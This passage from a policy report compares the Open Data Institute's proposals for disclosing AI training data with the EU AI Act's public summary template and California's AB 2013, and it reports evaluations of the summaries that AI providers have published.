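Voluntary best practice falls well short of what the ODI asked for in 2024, and companies that fear lawsuits have the least reason to follow it. The government's aim is also narrower, since its report concerns copyright. Guidance written for rights holders would probably cover the sources of data, but it need not cover how a developer filtered the data for harmful content or who labelled it. The government has a reasonable argument for waiting, because rules in the EU and parts of the United States are new and their effects are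 uncertain. But records that developers do not make in the meantime will be hard to reconstruct later.

### From developers' disclosure to AI-ready data

In early 2025 the Open Data Institute (ODI) still hoped for "drastically improved transparency about the composition of training data", and expected its own index to contribute. Most of its later work instead addresses the public bodies, researchers and companies that publish datasets. The ODI wants them to make their data "AI-ready", meaning that AI practitioners can find it, use it, and understand its origin and limits.

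*An actionable framework for AI-ready data* (Majithia, Carey-Wilson and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for the data itself, its metadata (information describing the data) and the infrastructure around it, such as version control. It draws on the research literature, interviews with five experts and the ODI's experience. The metadata should include who collected the data and how, how the data has changed, and its licence. The paper recommends Croissant as one format for the metadata. Much of this also appears in the ODI's 2024 list of what AI developers should disclose, but the 2026 framework places the duty on dataset publishers.

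They tried the framework on part of Re-LAION, the cleaned-up successor to LAION-5B. The data met the criteria for standards and consistency but failed on de-identification, because LAION had concentrated on removing images of child abuse and had not explicitly dealt with faces, number plates and other personal information. This result is more useful than a bare openness score because developers can use it to see what to fix before using the data. The assessors could reach it only because they had access to the dataset.

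Even publishers committed to openness have much to improve. The Open Data Institute (2025) reviewed ten open datasets and found that only one, CommonCorpus, used a current metadata standard such as Croissant. For most of the datasets, the rules on access and use were in documents that software cannot apply.

The British government has been more willing to take up this part of the ODI's work. Its *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* cites the ODI's framework in defining AI-ready data. The guidelines cover data the government already controls, so it can follow them without confronting AI companies. In September 2026 the ODI extended this work by launching Data Foundations for AI, its initiative on governments' data, with the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data. The ODI has since asked how communities should take part in decisions about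 that data.

The ODI's emphasis has clearly moved towards the supply of good data, although it has not withdrawn its demands on developers, and its work on Croissant serves both aims. Better documentation by publishers makes disclosure easier for a willing developer, which can link to a record that already exists. It does not reveal which datasets a secretive developer has used, and most pages that a company copies from the web have no such record.

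## How the EU's training-data summaries compare with what the ODI asked for

The European Union has the kind of law that the ODI wanted in Britain. Article 53(1)(d) of its AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, a category close to foundation models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The provider is the organisation that places the model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are. Open-source developers must also publish a summary, although the Act exempts many of them from other documentation requirements.

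Under Recital 107, in the Act's preamble, the summary should help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders" to enforce their rights, while protecting trade secrets. It should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed. The Act left the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to strike that balance in a compulsory template. The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). In the notice, the Commission also expects summaries to help people whose personal data developers use, firms that build on the models, and researchers. These are much the same groups as in the ODI's case for disclosure.

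The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission, providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026, and a provider that breaches it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but not whether the training data included a particular work.

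### The template, part by part

In the first part, the provider identifies itself, the model and any existing model it modified, with a link to the earlier model's summary if there is one. This link would prevent some of the gaps left when one model card doesn't link to the next. The provider then ticks a size range for each modality, such as text or images. For text the ranges are under 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so two models in the middle range could differ in the amount of training text by a factor of 10,000. The provider also describes the types of content and the languages, and gives the date of the newest data.

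The second part covers sources, and the detail required depends on the kind of source. Providers must name and link to each "large" public dataset, meaning one that exceeds 3% of the public data they used for a given modality. For data licensed from rights holders, they need only state that they have licences and for which modalities. They must name other private datasets only if these are publicly known. They must also state whether they trained on data from their users, and name any model on the market that they used to generate synthetic data.

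Providers that crawled websites, or paid someone else to, must name the crawler, describe its behaviour, give the dates of the crawl and describe the kinds of site it covered. They must also list the top 10% of the domain names, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small and medium-sized firms must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large company that took content from 3 million domains would therefore list 300,000, and a small firm with the same crawl would list 1,000.

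An illustrator's personal website would probably fall below both cutoffs. A novelist who posts stories on a large platform would probably find the platform in the list, but not learn whether the stories were in the data. The Commission recommends that providers answer rights holders who ask about unlisted domains, but this is voluntary. The domain rule also excludes public archives such as Common Crawl, which providers report as datasets. Rights holders can search such an archive if the summary identifies the snapshot the provider used.

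In the third part, on data processing, providers describe how they respected rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining and how they kept illegal content out of the training data.

To protect trade secrets, the Commission does not require model providers to disclose the exact mix of sources. It justifies requiring little detail about licensed data by saying that the rights holders are parties to the contracts and so already know about them. This meets the needs of publishers that sold licences, but not those of researchers who want to know which publishers' views a model was trained on.

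### The template and the ten indicators

The table compares the template with the ten data indicators that the ODI borrowed for its study of AI incidents.

| Indicator | Covered? | What providers must report |
|---|---|---|
| Data size | Partly | A broad range for each modality |
| Data sources | Partly | The names of large public datasets and top crawled domains, but not of licensors |
| Data creators | Barely | Languages and, for crawled data, some geographical or demographic characteristics |
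| Data source selection | Barely | How they chose parts of a large public dataset, and which opt-outs they honoured |
| Data curation | Not at all | Nothing beyond opt-outs and the removal of illegal content |
| Data augmentation | Partly | Synthetic data, but not the use of AI to clean or enrich other data |
| Harmful data filtration | Partly | Measures against illegal content, but not against harmful content that is legal |
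| Copyrighted data | Partly | Respect for opt-outs and, for some datasets, whether the content is protected |
| Data licence | Partly | Whether they hold commercial licences, but not the terms |
| Personal information | Partly | Use of users' data and, for some datasets, whether the content is personal |

The Commission's template covers none of the ten fully. It requires developers to say a good deal about sources and rights but hardly anything about curation. Developers in the ODI's study did almost the reverse, choosing to describe curation far more often than copyright or licences. The template's emphasis suits a law meant to help people enforce their rights, but it is less useful to a company choosing a model, which may want to know whether a filter removed most of the text in a minority language.

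Some of the template's fields go beyond the indicators. One is the crawler's name, which a website owner can use to block it. The Commission requires information about every stage of training, as the ODI had asked, but excludes documents that a model only looks up while answering. The ODI wanted those reported too.

Open Future, a European think tank, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission settled for broad ranges where precise figures were possible. It had drafted a stricter template with the Mozilla Foundation. The final rule's domain list is arguably wider than the draft's, which was set at the top 5% or 100,000 domains (Open Future, 2024). However, the draft's list would have been weighted, and the draft also covered how a crawler chose its starting pages and the links it followed.

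### The Code of Practice and the ODI's advice

Article 53 also requires fuller documentation, separate from the public summary. Providers must give one version to the AI Office and national authorities on request, and another to companies that build products on the model. Under the Act's annexes, the regulators' version must explain how the provider obtained and selected its data, and both versions must cover curation. Some of what the public summary lacks is therefore written down, but the public has no right to see it. Providers can show compliance with these and other duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, whose Transparency chapter includes a form for the documentation.

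The ODI commented twice on drafts of the Code. It wanted documentation in formats that software can read, and recommended Croissant for datasets. It proposed a modular framework, in which the documentation required would depend on a model's risks and complexity, and wanted small firms to be able to give approximate figures. Its more specific requests included the full legal name of any company that labelled data, and guidance on describing a combined dataset whose parts have different licences. It also wanted crawlers to obey robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner sets out which pages crawlers may visit.

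The final Code overlaps with some of this advice. Signatories commit to following robots.txt, and the documentation form covers provenance and curation. But the form is an ordinary document to fill in, and the Code does not require Croissant. There is no evidence that the ODI caused the overlap. The ODI described robots.txt as widely accepted, and the Act's annexes required information on provenance and curation before drafting of the Code began.

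The EU's public template is mostly free text. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found the published summaries hard to locate and compare, so in *Recommendations* (2026) they propose more structured fields and a central portal for all summaries. Their findings support the ODI's request for machine-readable documentation, although they do not propose Croissant.

### What providers have published

The largest developers at first published almost nothing in the required form. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) reported that OpenAI, Google and Mistral, which had all signed the Code, had released GPT-5, Gemini 3 and the Mistral 3 models without meaningful summaries. OpenAI described its data in one sentence, which mentioned public information from the internet, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers.

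The first systematic assessment came in February 2026 from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only four labelled summaries and added a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They scored each document on up to 242 questions, giving each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 and weighting important questions more heavily. The transparency score reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score reflects whether readers can find and understand it.

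| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Phi-4's grades do not show that Microsoft broke the law. Microsoft had not labelled the document as an EU summary, and no summary was due until 2027 because it released the model before August 2025. The scores measure how well a provider fills in the template, which is not quite the same as how much it discloses. Bria AI, for example, received full marks for every applicable section on data sources, but it reports training only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. One researcher scored each summary and a second checked the result,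 so the lack of recorded disagreement is weak evidence that independent assessors would agree.

The same researchers argued in Tech Policy Press that if small teams could complete the template, well-funded laboratories could too. The argument is convincing about the work required, but disclosure carries little risk for a small developer that relies on public datasets and much more for a large company that runs its own crawler and faces several copyright suits.

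Many of the large companies had published summaries by the time enforcement began. In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) graded most summaries C for transparency and lower for usefulness. No provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires this. Anthropic's summary, for instance, gave no domains, although Reddit had sued the company in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. Most providers that named Common Crawl did not specify which version, so rights holders could not check whether it included their work. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did.

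By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. Ten received B+ or better for both transparency and usefulness, none of them from the largest AI companies. All six graded summaries from OpenAI received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Google's two received C+ and C. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, but by December it had also found summaries from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. The prospect of fines probably explains much of the increase in summaries, but it has not yet made the large companies' summaries much more informative.

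The lab also listed 46 models whose summaries it could not find. They include several of IBM's Granite models, even though IBM has the highest score recorded in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose about their models. The list is preliminary, and some of the models may not need their own summary because one document can cover several models trained on the same data.

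The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said, without naming the companies, that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright compliance. The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, reports that the AI Office is also investigating the summaries. None of these accounts reports a fine against a provider. The easiest place to start enforcement would be the missing domain lists, because checking whether a provider has supplied one is simpler than deciding whether a summary is "sufficiently detailed".

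### California's law

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data since 1 January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the law's 12 topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, copyright, licences, personal information, and any cleaning or processing. These topics are broader than those in the EU's template and closer to the ten indicators. But California sets no minimum level of detail like the EU's 10% rule, so a developer can address every topic in general terms. The law also covers systems released since the start of 2022 and leaves penalties to other legislation.

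xAI's challenge to the law is still undecided. The federal judge who ruled against the company in March 2026 refused only to suspend the law while the case continued. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal against that refusal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. Open Future contends, to the contrary, that the large developers all train on nearly the same public material, so their domain lists would look alike and reveal no competitive secret. Comparing the lists would help settle the question, but no large developer has published one. xAI has meanwhile published disclosures under both laws.

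### Contents or reasons

Orr wants developers to explain why they chose their data, and doubts that longer lists would help much. He calls the current statements "transparency theater", a phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek. He thinks developers' reasons for choosing a dataset determine whose data they include and who suffers if they choose badly.

The ODI is closer to Orr on this than the Commission is. It reserved the top band of its index for providers that explain their decisions unprompted, and in its comments on the Code it wanted providers to report how they gathered data, who took part and whether they followed ethical guidelines. The Commission expressly left out selection practices meant to make a model more capable. But the ODI also recommends standard, machine-readable fields, and reasons are hard to put into that format.

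There is a good case for keeping the public template simple. Recital 107 rules out technical detail, so the Commission had limited room to demand more. Facts are also easier to check than reasons. A website's owner can compare a crawler's name and dates with the site's visitor records, but nobody outside a company can verify that it chose a source "for quality". Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* therefore treats the summary as a starting point for people's own investigations. Providers have also been vague about facts that the template explicitly requires, so an open-ended question about their reasons would probably get vague answers too.

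Orr is still right that the choice of pages matters, and providers can describe some of that choice factually. Open Future's draft included questions about which pages a crawler starts from and which links it follows. Adding these to the template would provide some of the explanation that Orr and the ODI want, and providers would find it harder to answer with generalities. But the answers would be of little use until providers also publish the domain lists that the law already requires.
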